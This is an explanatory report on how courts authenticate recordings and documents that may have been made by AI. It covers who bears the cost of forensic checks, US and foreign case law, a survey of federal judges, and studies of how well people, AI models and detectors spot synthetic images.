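# Who pays to check whether evidence was made by AI, in courts and institutions with little money

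## What must be shown before a court accepts a recording or document?

In the law of evidence, authentication means showing that an item is what the party offering it says it is. The party must link a letter to its supposed writer, or a recording to the person whose voice is on it. The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn reminded a Stanford class that courts had to deal with faked double-exposure photographs as early as the 1860s (Starling Lab, *This Isn't Our First Rodeo*, 2026). Generative AI, meaning software that produces text, images, sound or video on request, has made forgery cheap. *Deepfakes in Court* (Dalal, Gao and colleagues, 2024) noted that online services could already imitate a particular person's voice from less than a minute of sample audio. Checking remains expensive, because a forensic expert can cost tens of thousands of dollars, according to Delfino's *Deepfake Evidence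 Battles May Exacerbate Justice Inequities* (2025).

Because of that gap, a rule about proof also determines who pays. Synthetic evidence is a document, image, audio or video that generative AI has wholly or partly made and that a party offers as proof. A deepfake is a realistic but false image, audio recording or video made with AI. The proponent, who offers a suspect item, or the opponent, who challenges it, may have to pay to check it. The state may pay, for instance through a police laboratory or legal aid, or the court may pay from its own budget. Sometimes a donor funds the examiner. A technology company can also cover part of the cost if it builds phones, cameras or AI products that record where a file came from.

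Suppose a tenant sues her landlord for harassment. Her main evidence is a voice note she received through a messaging app, in which he threatens to change the locks while she is at work. He says he never recorded it.

### The two US standards

Courts decide whether to consider an item at all (admissibility) separately from how much it counts (weight). In a US jury trial, the judge rules on admissibility and the jury decides weight. A judge sitting without a jury decides both. Admitting the voice note does not mean that the court has found it genuine.

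Federal Rule of Evidence 901 sets the test in US federal courts, and most states have a similar rule. The party offering an item must produce evidence "sufficient to support a finding" of authenticity, meaning that a reasonable person could conclude the item is genuine. *Authenticating Digital Evidence* (Grimm, Capra and Joseph, 2017) starts from this test for emails, texts, tweets, websites and Facebook posts. The official notes to the rule, in the U.S. Code (2011), treat authentication as part of relevance and give the example of a telephone call that may be irrelevant because nobody has identified the speaker. When relevance depends on a disputed fact, Rule 104(b) applies, and the judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find the fact.

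For many other preliminary questions, such as whether a witness is qualified as an expert, Rule 104(a) leaves the decision to the judge, who must personally find the fact more likely than not. The difference matters most in doubtful cases. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the voice note is genuine. Under the lower standard, the judge should still admit it if a reasonable juror who heard the tenant could find it more likely than not to be genuine. Under the higher standard, the judge would exclude it, and the tenant would have to find more proof or do without her main evidence.

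Specialists do not always distinguish between the two standards. Dalal and colleagues, who include one sitting and one retired federal judge, describe Rule 901 as requiring a showing that authenticity is more likely than not, yet still call it a low bar. The text of the rule and its notes point to the lower standard. Rules 104(a) and 104(b), which separate the two standards, are under review. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, recommended releasing amendments to both for public comment.

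Rule 901 also lists ways to meet the test, some much more expensive than others. The most common is testimony from a witness with knowledge. In *State v. Gray*, a 2014 North Carolina case included in the UNC School of Government's *Key Concepts*, testimony from the person who received some text messages and the detective who photographed them was enough. Anyone who knows a speaker's voice may identify it. A party can also point to distinctive features, such as a nickname, a spelling habit or a reference to something only the supposed author would know. Another way is to describe the process that produced the item and show that it gives accurate results, which usually requires someone who understands the system. In *State v. Crawley*, a 2011 North Carolina case, a telephone company employee and a detective identified a set of phone records, and the court left any doubt about their accuracy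 to the jury.

Cheap voice copying weakens the cheapest of these methods, because the tenant may sincerely believe she recognises her landlord's voice and be wrong. According to Starling Lab, Pfefferkorn's answer is that judges can adopt a stricter reading, currently a minority one, and accept a witness's word only if the witness was at the scene. That would work tolerably well for a video of a street fight but badly for a voice note, because the only person certain to have been present at the recording is the speaker, and the landlord denies making it.

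Even if an item passes Rule 901, a judge can exclude it under Rule 403 if the danger of unfair prejudice, or of misleading the jury, substantially outweighs its value as proof. Dalal and colleagues want judges to hold a hearing well before trial and to use Rule 403 more readily against suspected fakes, because research suggests that a convincing video can sway jurors who know it may be false. Pfefferkorn argues that courts have handled earlier forgeries under the existing rules and should not make authentication stricter. An early hearing would probably catch more fakes, but it would also give poor litigants less time to find an expert.

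### Who must prove what

The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the court, and the party who bears it loses if the court remains undecided. In a civil claim, the claimant normally bears it. If the judge hears all the evidence about the voice note and still cannot tell whether the landlord made the threat, the tenant has failed to prove it.

An initial showing is the smaller amount of evidence a challenger must produce before the court will look into a claim of fakery at all. A landlord could make this showing with phone records proving that he sent no message that evening, but not by saying only "that could be AI." The tenant may still carry the burden of persuasion after that. The current Rule 901 sets no special initial showing for claims of AI fakery, though a draft Rule 901(c) would add one. These legal devices each require a different person to spend money at a different stage,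 and a court can combine them.

A party may offer a fake as genuine, and the honest opponent then needs help to expose it. Or a party may attack an honest opponent's genuine material as fake, a tactic lawyers call the deepfake defence. Delfino recounts that Guy Reffitt's lawyer claimed incriminating video was a deepfake before a federal court convicted Reffitt over the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. A rule that always makes the party offering the evidence pay for checking protects people against forgeries but punishes those who hold real recordings, and making the other side pay has the reverse effect. A fair rule on cost is hard to write because the judge does not know at the outset which kind of dispute it is.

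In a 2019 article on deepfakes, the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron used the term "liar's dividend", now the usual name for the advantage a dishonest party gains because everyone knows that fakes exist. A person caught on a genuine recording can now deny that it is real instead of having to explain it away. Even sensible public warnings about deepfakes make the denial more plausible. According to Pfefferkorn, US courts have so far readily rejected such claims when nothing supports them. But a claim that would fail in court can still help the party making it if the other side settles for less because it cannot afford to answer.

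### When everyone knows that AI made it

People sometimes openly declare that material they bring to court was made with AI. The best-known example is a video of Christopher Pelkey, whom Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed in a road-rage confrontation in Arizona in 2021. A jury convicted Horcasitas of manslaughter. At the sentencing in May 2025, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video of nearly four minutes in which an AI likeness of her brother spoke words she had written and forgave his killer. The video included a disclaimer, and the defence did not object. Martinson (2025), in *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements*, counted ten spoken statements and nearly fifty written ones. But the judge, Todd Lang, singled out the video. "I love that AI," he said, according to ABA Journal's *Likeness of man killed in road-rage incident gives impact statement at sentencing*, and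 he imposed ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had sought.

OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot, an AI video of him addresses* (2025) reports that Maura Grossman, a University of Waterloo professor who co-wrote *Deepfakes in Court*, saw no major legal or ethical problem with the video at the time. She reasoned that a judge, not a jury, had watched it and that nobody had submitted it as evidence as such.

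On 30 September 2026 the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence and ordered a new sentencing. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains the court's reasoning. The family could properly show the genuine footage in the presentation, but the synthetic part was not reliable enough because it showed the victim speaking words his sister had imagined. Telling the judge that AI had made it did not fix this. The court compared the video with photographs in an earlier murder case, *State v. Rose*, which showed a dead police officer's children at his grave. Those photographs came close to the limit, but they recorded a real moment. The AI video "crossed that line", according to the ruling, quoted in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge* (Gault, 2026). Wales told Gault that she is prepared to read the same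 script aloud herself at the new hearing.

*State v. Horcasitas* (Arizona Court of Appeals, 2026) did not require a forensic examiner. Under Rule 901, the video was what the family claimed it was, an AI likeness of a dead man. The dispute was over what a court may do with such a video, which a judge can decide without forensic testing. The case was still expensive. The docket lists lawyers for the state, the defendant and the victims, and the appeal, which opened in May 2025, took almost seventeen months to decide.

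### Who chooses the expert

Legal systems differ in who chooses the expert when a dispute depends on whether a file is genuine. In the United States and other common-law countries, the parties usually hire their own experts. A rich party can hire two while a poor party may have none, in which case the judge hears expert evidence from only one side. In France and Germany, the judge usually appoints the expert, so both parties get the same report, though the court can require a party to pay an advance on the fee before work starts. A party who wants to expose mistakes in that report may have to pay another expert to review it.

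US judges can also appoint an expert under Federal Rule of Evidence 706. Delfino notes that the parties typically split the cost and that hardship rarely excuses anyone from paying.

### The tenant's voice note, from offer to ruling

Suppose the tenant is claiming $3,000 before a judge without a jury, in a US state that applies a rule like Rule 901, and the note is genuine.

1. She has to keep the message in the form in which it arrived, because a copy that she plays aloud and re-records on another phone loses much of what an examiner would look for. This is free while her phone works. If she must hand the phone over for examination, she needs another one.

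2. At the hearing she offers the note. She testifies that it came from the landlord's number, that she knows his voice and that it answers a message she had sent about repairs. She loses a day's pay, and if she has a lawyer she pays for the lawyer's time.

3. The landlord objects that the voice is an AI copy. The objection takes one sentence and costs him almost nothing. If the court demands an initial showing, he has to spend something: a little for a sworn statement and a set of phone records, more for an expert's preliminary opinion.

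4. The judge rules on admissibility. Under the lower standard the tenant's testimony will probably do, and nobody hires an examiner at this stage. Under the higher standard a doubtful judge will want more, perhaps the messaging company's records or an examination of the phone, and the tenant pays for these as proponent.

5. With the note admitted, she must decide whether to pay for an expert to strengthen it. Say that a report would raise her chance of winning from 50 to 90 per cent. That improvement is worth 40 per cent of 3,000 dollars, or 1,200 dollars, and any fee above 1,200 dollars costs her more than she can expect to gain. If she could recover the fee whenever she won, she would expect to bear only a tenth of it, and a report costing up to 12,000 dollars would make sense on paper. She would still have to find the cash first. US law seldom lets a winning party recover such fees anyway.

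6. If either side brings an expert, the expert has to attend and answer questions, and the other side may ask for time to find its own. The court spends another half-day of a judge's time, and both parties pay their lawyers again.

7. The judge decides what weight the note deserves and rules on the claim. An undecided judge must rule against the tenant, since she carries the burden of persuasion. So the low standard for admissibility spared her an expense at step 4 without removing the reason to incur it at step 5.

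If the tenant had forged the note, the same steps would work against the landlord. She would probably get it admitted by testifying falsely, at the cost of a day's pay. He would then have to either hire an expert, for more than the claim is worth, or hope the judge believed his denial.

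## How often have courts faced suspected AI fakes, and what did they do?

Few federal judges in the United States have had to deal with a claim that a video, photograph or audio item is a deepfake. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the US federal courts, surveyed all district, magistrate and bankruptcy judges and the judges of two specialised courts. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, had requested the survey. Of the 931 judges who replied (45 per cent), 15 reported that a litigant had challenged such an item as a deepfake.

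Ten of the 15 judges had faced one challenge, one had faced two, and four had faced three or four, for a total of 24 to 28 challenges in 2024 and 2025. Most of these judges had faced them only in civil cases.

Even this small count is imprecise. Only four judges gave enough detail for the researchers to find the case. In *United States v. Sheffler*, the parties disputed a zoomed-in clip of footage that the court had already admitted, which is a different problem. In *Freedman Normand Friedland LLP v. Cyrulnik*, the expert report supporting the challenge arrived too late, so the order shows little about how the judge would have resolved the dispute. Both cases date from before 2024. In the third case, the researchers found no evidentiary dispute on the docket. The fourth, *United States v. Hernandez*, involved a proven fake.

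The researchers also asked whether a challenger should have to make an initial showing before the judge looks further, and whether the authentication rules should change.

| | Judges who had met a challenge | Judges who had not |
|---|---|---|
| Required, or would require, an initial showing | 8 of 17 | 745 of 905 |
| Of those who described the showing: a reasoned argument | 3 of 8 | 240 of 679 |
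| Minimal evidence, such as a sworn statement | 2 of 8 | 283 of 679 |
| Expert evidence | 2 of 8 | 22 of 679 |
| Want the authentication rules amended | 5 of 15 | 487 of 889 |

(The 17 in the first row include two judges who skipped the opening question.)

Most judges who had never faced a suspected AI fake would want the challenger to support the claim, and most of them would accept something cheap. One would want "a reason to doubt the authenticity other than speculation". Others mentioned a visible flaw in the video, or proof that the person shown had never been to the place in the picture. The researchers classed each answer by the least the judge would accept. A sworn statement costs a litigant very little, and only 3 per cent of these judges would insist on an expert.

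Of the eight judges who had required a showing from the party objecting to the evidence, two wanted expert evidence. Eight judges are too few to support a percentage, but a litigant before either of those two has to find an examiner before the court will consider the objection. Among the judges without experience of the issue, 26 said they would ask the party offering the evidence for more information, which puts the first expense on that party.

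Of the judges who had never faced a deepfake challenge, 55 per cent wanted a rule amendment, but two thirds of those who had faced one did not. Daniel Capra, the law professor who serves as the committee's reporter, told its members that a majority of respondents favoured a rule. That is correct, but nearly all of that majority had never faced such a challenge. The experienced judges may have found the present rules good enough, or they may have seen weak challenges that would have failed under any rule.

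### What the survey could not count

The survey covered only federal judges, but most evictions, divorces, protective orders and small claims in the United States go to state courts. The parties in these cases are also the least likely to have a lawyer, let alone an examiner. Scott Schlegel, a state appeal judge in Louisiana, described the danger in an NBC News interview reprinted in the committee's papers. He said his wife could clone his voice with free or inexpensive software and take a threatening message to any courthouse in the country, and the judge would sign the restraining order "every single time." A judge can often grant a temporary order before the other side has a chance to object.

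The researchers asked about challenges by litigants, so the answers would leave out fakes that fooled everyone and fakes that a judge spotted without an objection from the parties. They also asked only about video, photographs and audio. Erica Yew, a judge in Santa Clara County, California, also worries about doctored deeds and fabricated phone messages. She told NBC News that she thinks AI fakes reach the courts much more often than is publicly reported, and that she knows of no place where courts can record them. This is her impression, but without such a record there is no good figure to check it against.

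*Hernandez* shows how a fake can do serious harm and leave almost no trace. An informant gave the US government false audiovisual evidence, and an innocent person was indicted because of it. The government later asked the court to dismiss that case without explanation, and the researchers found no ruling on authenticity in its docket. The details came out on 21 January 2026, when a federal judge in western Texas sentenced the informant for obstruction of justice. The government has acknowledged that the evidence was false, but the researchers don't say how the informant made it, so AI may or may not have played a part.

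Insurers routinely check claims, and they have reported sharper increases. According to an article by the forensic examiner Lars Daniel, also in the committee's papers, the British loss adjuster McLarens saw suspected fake documents rise by 300 per cent in the first quarter of 2023. The insurer Allianz warned of a threefold jump in manipulated images, video and documents. These increases are hard to interpret without the starting numbers, and some suspected fakes may be genuine. Still, an insurer has staff to check each claim and money at stake in each one, while a small-claims court has neither.

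Capra used to think a deepfake rule would rarely apply, because he could find no reported cases. By April 2026 he had collected several, most of them decided that year.

### The judge who found the fakes herself

In March 2025, the plaintiffs in *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, asked for judgment without a trial and submitted videos, photographs and messages as evidence. Practice Source's *What happens when AI deepfakes fool a judge?* notes that they had no lawyer. Judge Victoria Kolakowski herself noticed signs that somebody had created or altered some of the evidence with generative AI. eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025) lists nine exhibits that she suspected.

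She could compare them with an exhibit that appeared to show a real video conversation with a witness, Geri Haas. Two other exhibits were presented as showing the same person giving testimony, but the accent, rhythm, choice of words and gestures were quite different. The speaker talked in a monotone, and the mouth movements did not match the words. The picture also looped, according to Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts*. In a photograph supposedly taken by a doorbell camera, the background was in black and white but the man was in colour.

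Another clue was in one video's metadata, the information a device stores in a file about how and when the file was made. The metadata listed an iPhone 6 as the source, but the plaintiffs' account depended on a feature available only on the iPhone 15 and newer models. Reading metadata doesn't require a laboratory, but someone has to think to check it and know what the phone could do.

At a hearing on 12 June 2025, one of the plaintiffs said some witnesses in the suspect material were dead or that she could not reach them. The judge then ordered the plaintiffs to explain why she should not end their case, according to EDRM, an organisation for specialists in electronic evidence. She also rejected their sworn account of a set of text messages, which PilieroMazza's *Artificial Intelligence or Artificial Interference* says "strain[ed] credulity" in the court's view. She thought a fine would be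 too light and a referral for prosecution too severe, and on 9 September 2025 she dismissed the case for good.

Nobody hired an examiner. The judge did the checking herself, on public time, over about six months, while the defendants had to keep defending the case. She could do this because the fakes were poor. Capra called the material "one of the worst deepfakes ever". The judge remained suspicious of the other exhibits but wrote that the court lacked the "time, funding, or technical expertise" to test them. She did not need to, since the fakes she had already found were reason enough to end the case. If the only suspect exhibit had been one well-made video, she would have had to rule on it without obvious flaws or other proven fakes to rely on.

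The National Center for State Courts and the Thomson Reuters Institute have published a short, free guide for judges. It advises them to ask where an item came from, who has had access to it and whether anyone has altered it, and to look for other evidence that agrees with it. In *Mendones*, a remark about missing witnesses at a hearing hurt the plaintiffs' case as much as any technical detail, though a better-prepared forger would have had an answer ready.

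### Claims that a recording is fake

In most of the other reported cases, one party claimed the other side's recording was a deepfake. The leading US ruling is now *State v. Amyda*, from Iowa. A woman received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothing, her body and a distinctive tattoo on the man's hand, and she then identified him as Max Amyda. The police never recovered the device that recorded the video and could not establish the file's history (Brown, 2026, *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*).

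Amyda's lawyer argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. He also argued that the video was a copy of doubtful origin, since AI can now produce convincing fakes. The trial court admitted the video, and a jury convicted Amyda of third-degree sexual abuse. FindLaw reports that the Iowa Court of Appeals upheld the conviction in January 2026, relying on the victim's testimony. The appeals court treated the deepfake argument as a question of how much weight to give the video, and the defence had told the jury that the video was fake.

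The Iowa Supreme Court unanimously agreed on 9 October 2026, according to On Brief (2026), a blog about Iowa appeals. In an opinion by Justice Mansfield, the court held that the victim's description was enough to support a finding that the video was what the prosecution said it was. The defence had pointed to well-known deepfakes, but Brown reports that it offered nothing to suggest that anyone had manipulated this video.

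The burden of proving the video therefore fell mainly on the victim, who had to describe it in detail to a court. No examiner could compare the file with the phone that made it, because there was no phone. Her evidence was strong, but neither it nor the court's reasoning rules out a fake built to match real photographs of the room and the person. That possibility troubled New York's highest court in *Matter of M.S.* (2026), though nothing suggested that anyone had made such a fake in Amyda's case.

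The ruling fits earlier decisions. In *Mooney v. State* (2024), Maryland's highest court said that a party offering a video does not have to rule out every possibility that it is false. A Colorado appeals court had said much the same in 2019, before convincing fakes became easy to make.

*DeMissie v. Ford*, decided by a federal court in Nevada in 2026, took more work. The plaintiff had sued a casino after an altercation with its security staff. He claimed that police body-camera footage and the casino's surveillance video contained words he never said, inserted with deepfake technology. His technical evidence was a 2.44-second jolt in the casino's footage, which he said could not occur naturally.

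The Las Vegas police answered with a sworn statement from a systems administrator that the department could not add sound or pictures to its recordings. Caesars, the casino company, submitted a report from a forensic audio and video analyst, who called the files "authentic and trustworthy". The judge also watched the footage privately and saw no sign of alteration. The plaintiff did not rebut any of this, and the judge held that the plaintiff's personal belief was not enough.

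To answer one man's allegation, the police had to provide a sworn statement, the casino company had to provide an expert's report, and a judge had to spend time on the dispute. Those defendants could manage that. If a cleaner had recorded the fracas on her own phone and the casino had made the same accusation against her, answering it would have taken the same work, and she would have had to find the money. The plaintiff had also asked the court to penalise the defendants for tampering, so he had to show that tampering was more likely than not. The judge did not have to decide how much the party offering evidence must prove when the other side raises a similar doubt about whether it is admissible.

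The dispute closest to the tenant's voice note is *Burnley v. Valentin*, from a federal court in Virginia, also in 2026. The plaintiff tried to enforce a settlement using a recording of a phone call, and the defendant said the voice on it was a deepfake. At a hearing, the plaintiff called a witness who knew the defendant's voice, and that was enough to authenticate the recording. Both sides had to prepare for the hearing, but nobody had to examine the file.

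Capra thinks that recognising a voice is too weak a proof now that voices can be copied so well. But stronger proof would have cost money, and at that stage the plaintiff would probably have had to pay for it. The same would be true for the tenant, who can more easily find a friend of the landlord than an audio examiner.

An Iowa court gave no effect to an unsupported claim, a Nevada court received a full technical answer to one, and a Virginia court held a hearing. The judges with experience in the survey were divided in roughly the same way, splitting eight to nine on whether to require anything from the challenger. Litigants in the United States cannot yet predict how much it will cost to answer a simple denial.

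Tesla told a California court that it could not confirm whether clips of its chief executive, Elon Musk, were authentic, because public figures are frequent targets of deepfakes. *Truth On Trial* (Sheehan, 2026) reports that the court refused to accept this, for fear that any public figure could use the same excuse to avoid responsibility. Tesla could still create work for the other side by saying that it was unsure about the clips, without having to claim that they were false.

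Some appeal judges want courts to be stricter with recordings in general. In the Eighth Circuit's *United States of America v. Bailey Belt*, decided on 14 July 2026, the government had relied on home security camera footage that it got from a relative of a possible suspect. The footage had gaps, the longest more than 22 minutes, and no witness explained them or how the camera worked. The federal appeal court refused to rehear the case, but two judges disagreed, and the written dissent argued that advances in AI call for a firmer foundation for recordings. Neither the gaps nor the dissent proved that anyone had faked the footage. The police could have tried to get the full recording from the camera company's server, which would have been fairly cheap.

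A lawyer who tells a jury without any basis that evidence is fake can also make the case more expensive. In *Lee v. City of Troy* (2021), defence counsel called the plaintiff's videos "manufactured", and a federal court in New York later overturned the judgment for the defendant, after both sides had already paid for one trial.

### When the prosecution has to prove that AI made it

A New Hampshire jury acquitted the influencer Jaxen Cole in September 2026, in the state's first deepfake prosecution. *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) treats the case as an example of how hard it has become to prove that AI generated something. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, so any doubt about how the content was made helps the defendant. But the acquittal alone does not show which part of the charge failed, so the technical evidence may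 not have been the reason.

Even so, the prosecution's task there was harder than in Iowa. Although a witness can recognise her own bedroom, she can hardly tell whether a particular piece of software made a video. She can say that she never did what the video shows, and the jury may believe her, but her testimony doesn't establish whether AI, ordinary editing or an actor produced it.

Governments can put far more effort into investigating a suspected fake than private litigants can. Sheehan describes an audio deepfake that caused public unrest in the United States. Investigators needed intensive forensic work, with help from the FBI, to confirm that AI had made the clip and to find its maker. The public paid for the investigation, and the police could demand records in ways an ordinary claimant cannot.

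### Canada, England and South Africa

As of late October 2026, Canada had no reported civil ruling on an attempt to use deepfake evidence, according to *Deepfake evidence risks developing faster than Canada's rules* (Mach, 2026). Emily Hazlett, a Canadian litigator, told Mach that the known disputes have mostly come up in criminal cases, where a party claimed that credible evidence was a deepfake. Hazlett warned against taking comfort from the low number, since a successful fake is one that nobody has caught.

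The Canada Evidence Act may also help explain the lack of Canadian rulings. It presumes that an electronic record is sound if the system that stored it was working properly. Kelly Friedman, another litigator, pointed out that many deepfakes would pass that test, because a phone stores a fake photograph just as reliably as a real one. The court then admits the item and considers how much weight to give it. When a party doesn't have to argue about admissibility, the case is less likely to produce a ruling that other lawyers can find, but persuading the judge still costs money.

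Sheehan briefly describes an English family case in which, unlike in most of the American ones, the challenge succeeded. One side produced an audio recording in which the father appeared to be violent, and digital forensic experts found that someone had heavily doctored it. The father's lawyer warned afterwards that most judges might not even consider that such material could be fake. The doctoring may have been ordinary editing without AI, but the cost problem is the same. Without experts, the father would have had only his denial against a recording that sounded like him.

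Sheehan was writing for lawyers in South Africa, but all the court disputes in the article come from abroad. Sheehan expects South African courts to want the most original version of a file available and to look at how the parties stored and handled it. Sheehan also expects parties to need metadata analysis and device examinations more often, and notes that this adds cost, especially for smaller firms and people on legal aid. These are a practitioner's expectations and do not come from a ruling.

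A country with few reported disputes may have few fakes, or few people able to find them. For a suspected fake to become a reported case, someone must notice it, afford to object, and pursue the objection until a judge writes a decision. Each step is less likely where lawyers and examiners are scarce.

### Why the challenges usually fail

Most of the challenges above failed because the challenger had no specific evidence that the item was fake. Amyda had only general examples of deepfakes, and the plaintiff in *DeMissie* had only a jolt in the footage and his own belief. The father in England won because he had an expert's findings.

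Getting that evidence can require access as well as money. In *United States v. Martinez*, a 2026 California case, a defendant claimed that some wiretap recordings were altered or made with AI and asked to inspect the equipment that captured them. The judge refused. The government would be able to authenticate the recordings by describing the process that produced them, and the defendant could put his argument to the jury. His claim may well have been baseless, but someone with a sound suspicion about a wiretap would need to see the same equipment to find the flaw. If refused, they would have to go to trial with only an accusation. Time can also run out, as it did for the expert report in *Freedman*.

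To a judge, a litigant who invented a claim of fakery looks much like one who is right but cannot pay for an examination, because neither has a report. Courts have good reason to reject unsupported claims, but in doing so they also reject some from honest litigants. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people make the claim, that 90 of them are wrong, and that only half of the other ten can pay for an examination that proves their point. A court that insists on specific evidence rejects 95 claims. It is right about 90 of them, and the other five come from people who were right but could not afford the examination.

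## How is a file examined, and how far can the result be trusted?

Most challengers lack the specific evidence that an examination of the file can provide. Much of that work needs no laboratory. An examiner usually begins with questions anyone could ask, then looks at the data inside the file, and examines the phone or camera last because that takes the most time and skill. A dispute can end at any stage. *Mendones* ended after a judge watched some videos and read one file's metadata.

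### Origin, custody and other evidence

The cheapest check is to ask the questions in the free guide for judges, about where an item came from and who has had access to it. An examiner will also want to know what device made it and where the original is. Asking requires no equipment, but the person asking must know which answers to follow up. A vague or changing answer can expose a forger, but honest people often have no answer, like the victim in *Amyda*. A consistent answer makes forgery less likely but does not rule it out.

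Capra, the evidence rules committee's reporter, has proposed a list of eight facts that could support a claim of AI fakery. According to *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026), they are missing or odd metadata, inconsistent timestamps, unexplained edits or compression marks, a copy offered without the original file, gaps in custody when tampering was possible, glitches in sound or synchronisation, known use of generative AI by the party offering the item, and independent evidence that contradicts it. Brinsa points out that a person could see or hear at most two of the eight. A challenger can look for several of the others without a laboratory, though the other side usually holds the original file and the custody records.

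The next step is corroboration, which means looking for other evidence that should exist if the recording is genuine. A street fight may appear on a second camera, and a phone call should appear in somebody's call records. *TRIED*, by anlen and Wojciak of the human rights organisation WITNESS, describes how journalists compare a video with satellite images, work out the time of day it shows, and look for related footage of the same event. Most of this takes patience and an internet connection. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Council gives judges similar advice. They should decide a claim of fakery on the rest of the evidence, neither accepting it because the technology exists nor dismissing it without consideration. The guidance cites *R. v. Medow*, in which an Ontario court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected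 an unsupported claim that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

Corroboration works best for public events. WITNESS's Deepfakes Rapid Response Force connects fact-checkers and journalists with forensic experts, and its cases include fabricated phone calls for which there was nothing to search for corroboration. The tenant's voice note presents the same problem. Call records and her own message about repairs can show that she and the landlord were in contact that evening, but they can't show what he said.

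### Metadata and file structure

Free software displays a file's metadata in seconds, and reading it takes only modest skill. Examining the file's structure is harder. Phones and apps arrange and compress data differently, so an examiner can compare a suspect file with reference files from the same model and look for signs that other software has saved it since. This requires training, a good set of reference files and usually a specialised program such as Amped Authenticate. That program's maker supplied the interview with the examiner Georg Jeitler in Forensic Focus' *The Impact Of AI And Deepfakes On Digital Evidence Authentication* (2026).

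A contradiction in a file's metadata can come close to settling whether it is genuine, as the impossible iPhone model did in *Mendones*. Consistent metadata is weaker evidence, because people can edit it. Missing metadata proves almost nothing, since social media and messaging services routinely discard or replace it when they process an upload. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (Ali, 2026) checked 200 AI-made images collected from the platform X and found that none still carried provenance data, the signed record of a file's origin and edits. If the landlord complains that the tenant's voice note has no metadata, the tenant can fairly answer that a genuine one might have none either.

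### Looking and listening

A trained examiner checks whether shadows and reflections are consistent, whether lips match words, and whether the echo suits the room. This takes ordinary equipment, plus software that enlarges images and displays sound as a graph. The method becomes less reliable as generators improve and leave fewer flaws. Joseph Pochron, who runs digital investigations at the firm Nardello & Co., said in July 2025 that his team had started transcribing suspect audio and studying the sentences for patterns that AI tools often produce. He expected even that to stop working within a year, according to Axios' *Courts aren't ready for AI-generated evidence* (2025).

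Judges and jurors have to look and listen without such training. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) measured how well people can tell genuine from synthetic photographs of the kind that turn up in consumer and insurance disputes. They collected 200 genuine pictures of cracked screens, spoiled food, dented cars, receipts and similar things. An AI model wrote a description of each picture, and six image generators each made a synthetic version from the description, which brought the full set, called SLED-1400, to 1,400 images. The researchers then asked 136 adults with no forensic training to judge ten genuine and ten synthetic images each.

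When the participants gave a verdict, they were right 64.8 per cent of the time. They accepted 34.6 per cent of the synthetic images as genuine and rejected 35.8 per cent of the genuine ones. Results varied widely between generators. The table gives the share of synthetic images that each group recognised and the results for two kinds of software.

| Source of the image | People | Four general AI models, average | Best of three specialised detectors |
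|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus (Alibaba) | 93.0% | 97.6% | 14.5% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 (Tencent) | 83.1% | 86.4% | 10.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Google) | 62.4% | 40.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (OpenAI) | 52.5% | 14.8% | 7.5% |
| Flux-2-Max (Black Forest Labs) | 51.0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image (Google) | 48.5% | 5.9% | 11.0% |
| Genuine photographs wrongly called synthetic | 35.8% | 0% | 2.5% or less |

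On pictures from the three hardest generators, people did about as well as chance. Looking longer did not help. The fastest fifth of answers were right 72 per cent of the time and the slowest fifth about 61 per cent, probably because people spend longer on pictures they can't decide about.

Participants made the most false accusations over receipts, calling 51.3 per cent of the genuine ones synthetic. They often pointed to creases, warping or crooked text, which are normal on thermal paper. They also missed 43.1 per cent of the synthetic images of damaged electronics. Both kinds of image are common in small-claims courts, so a judge relying on eyesight would probably disbelieve some honest claimants and accept some forgeries.

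The test differed from a hearing in ways that could raise or lower the figures. The researchers had told participants that some pictures were synthetic, which would make anyone more suspicious. Participants also could not enlarge the images and had no witness or case file.

In a larger study, Wang, Cerrone and Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including lawyers and judges, to sort 28 images, videos, audio clips and passages of text into authentic and AI-generated (Legal Theory Blog, *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion*, 2026). Participants did slightly worse than chance overall, scoring at chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text. They tended to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine and to dismiss genuine video and text as fabricated. Those with legal training did no better than the others.

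The two studies had different results on whether confident people are more accurate. In the SLED test, people who felt surer were right more often, up to 82 per cent of the time at the top of the confidence scale. Wang and colleagues found that confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, and that people felt surest about the type of material they judged least accurately. The SLED participants saw only photographs, some of them easy to judge, which may explain the difference. Until someone resolves it, a judge who feels certain that a recording is genuine should not treat that feeling as evidence.

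### Detector scores

A detector is software that scores how likely it is that AI made or altered a file. Using one takes little more than uploading the file, but interpreting the score is much harder because it requires knowing how the detector has performed on similar files.

In the SLED test, researchers used four general-purpose AI models as detectors: GPT-5.1, two Gemini 3 models and Qwen3-VL. None labelled a genuine photograph synthetic, but they missed most of the synthetic images from the better generators. They almost always reported high confidence, and they were less accurate when their reported confidence was higher. One synthetic image showed burnt toast served beside freshly diced tomatoes. A participant rejected it, reasoning that nobody would plate burnt food like that. All four models accepted it as genuine, and one cited the natural-looking textures and lighting.

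The three specialised detectors did even worse. One caught none of the 1,200 synthetic images, another caught 1.2 per cent and the best caught 9.2 per cent. They were designed between 2020 and 2023, well before the generators they were tested on, so the result is better evidence about old detectors than about current ones.

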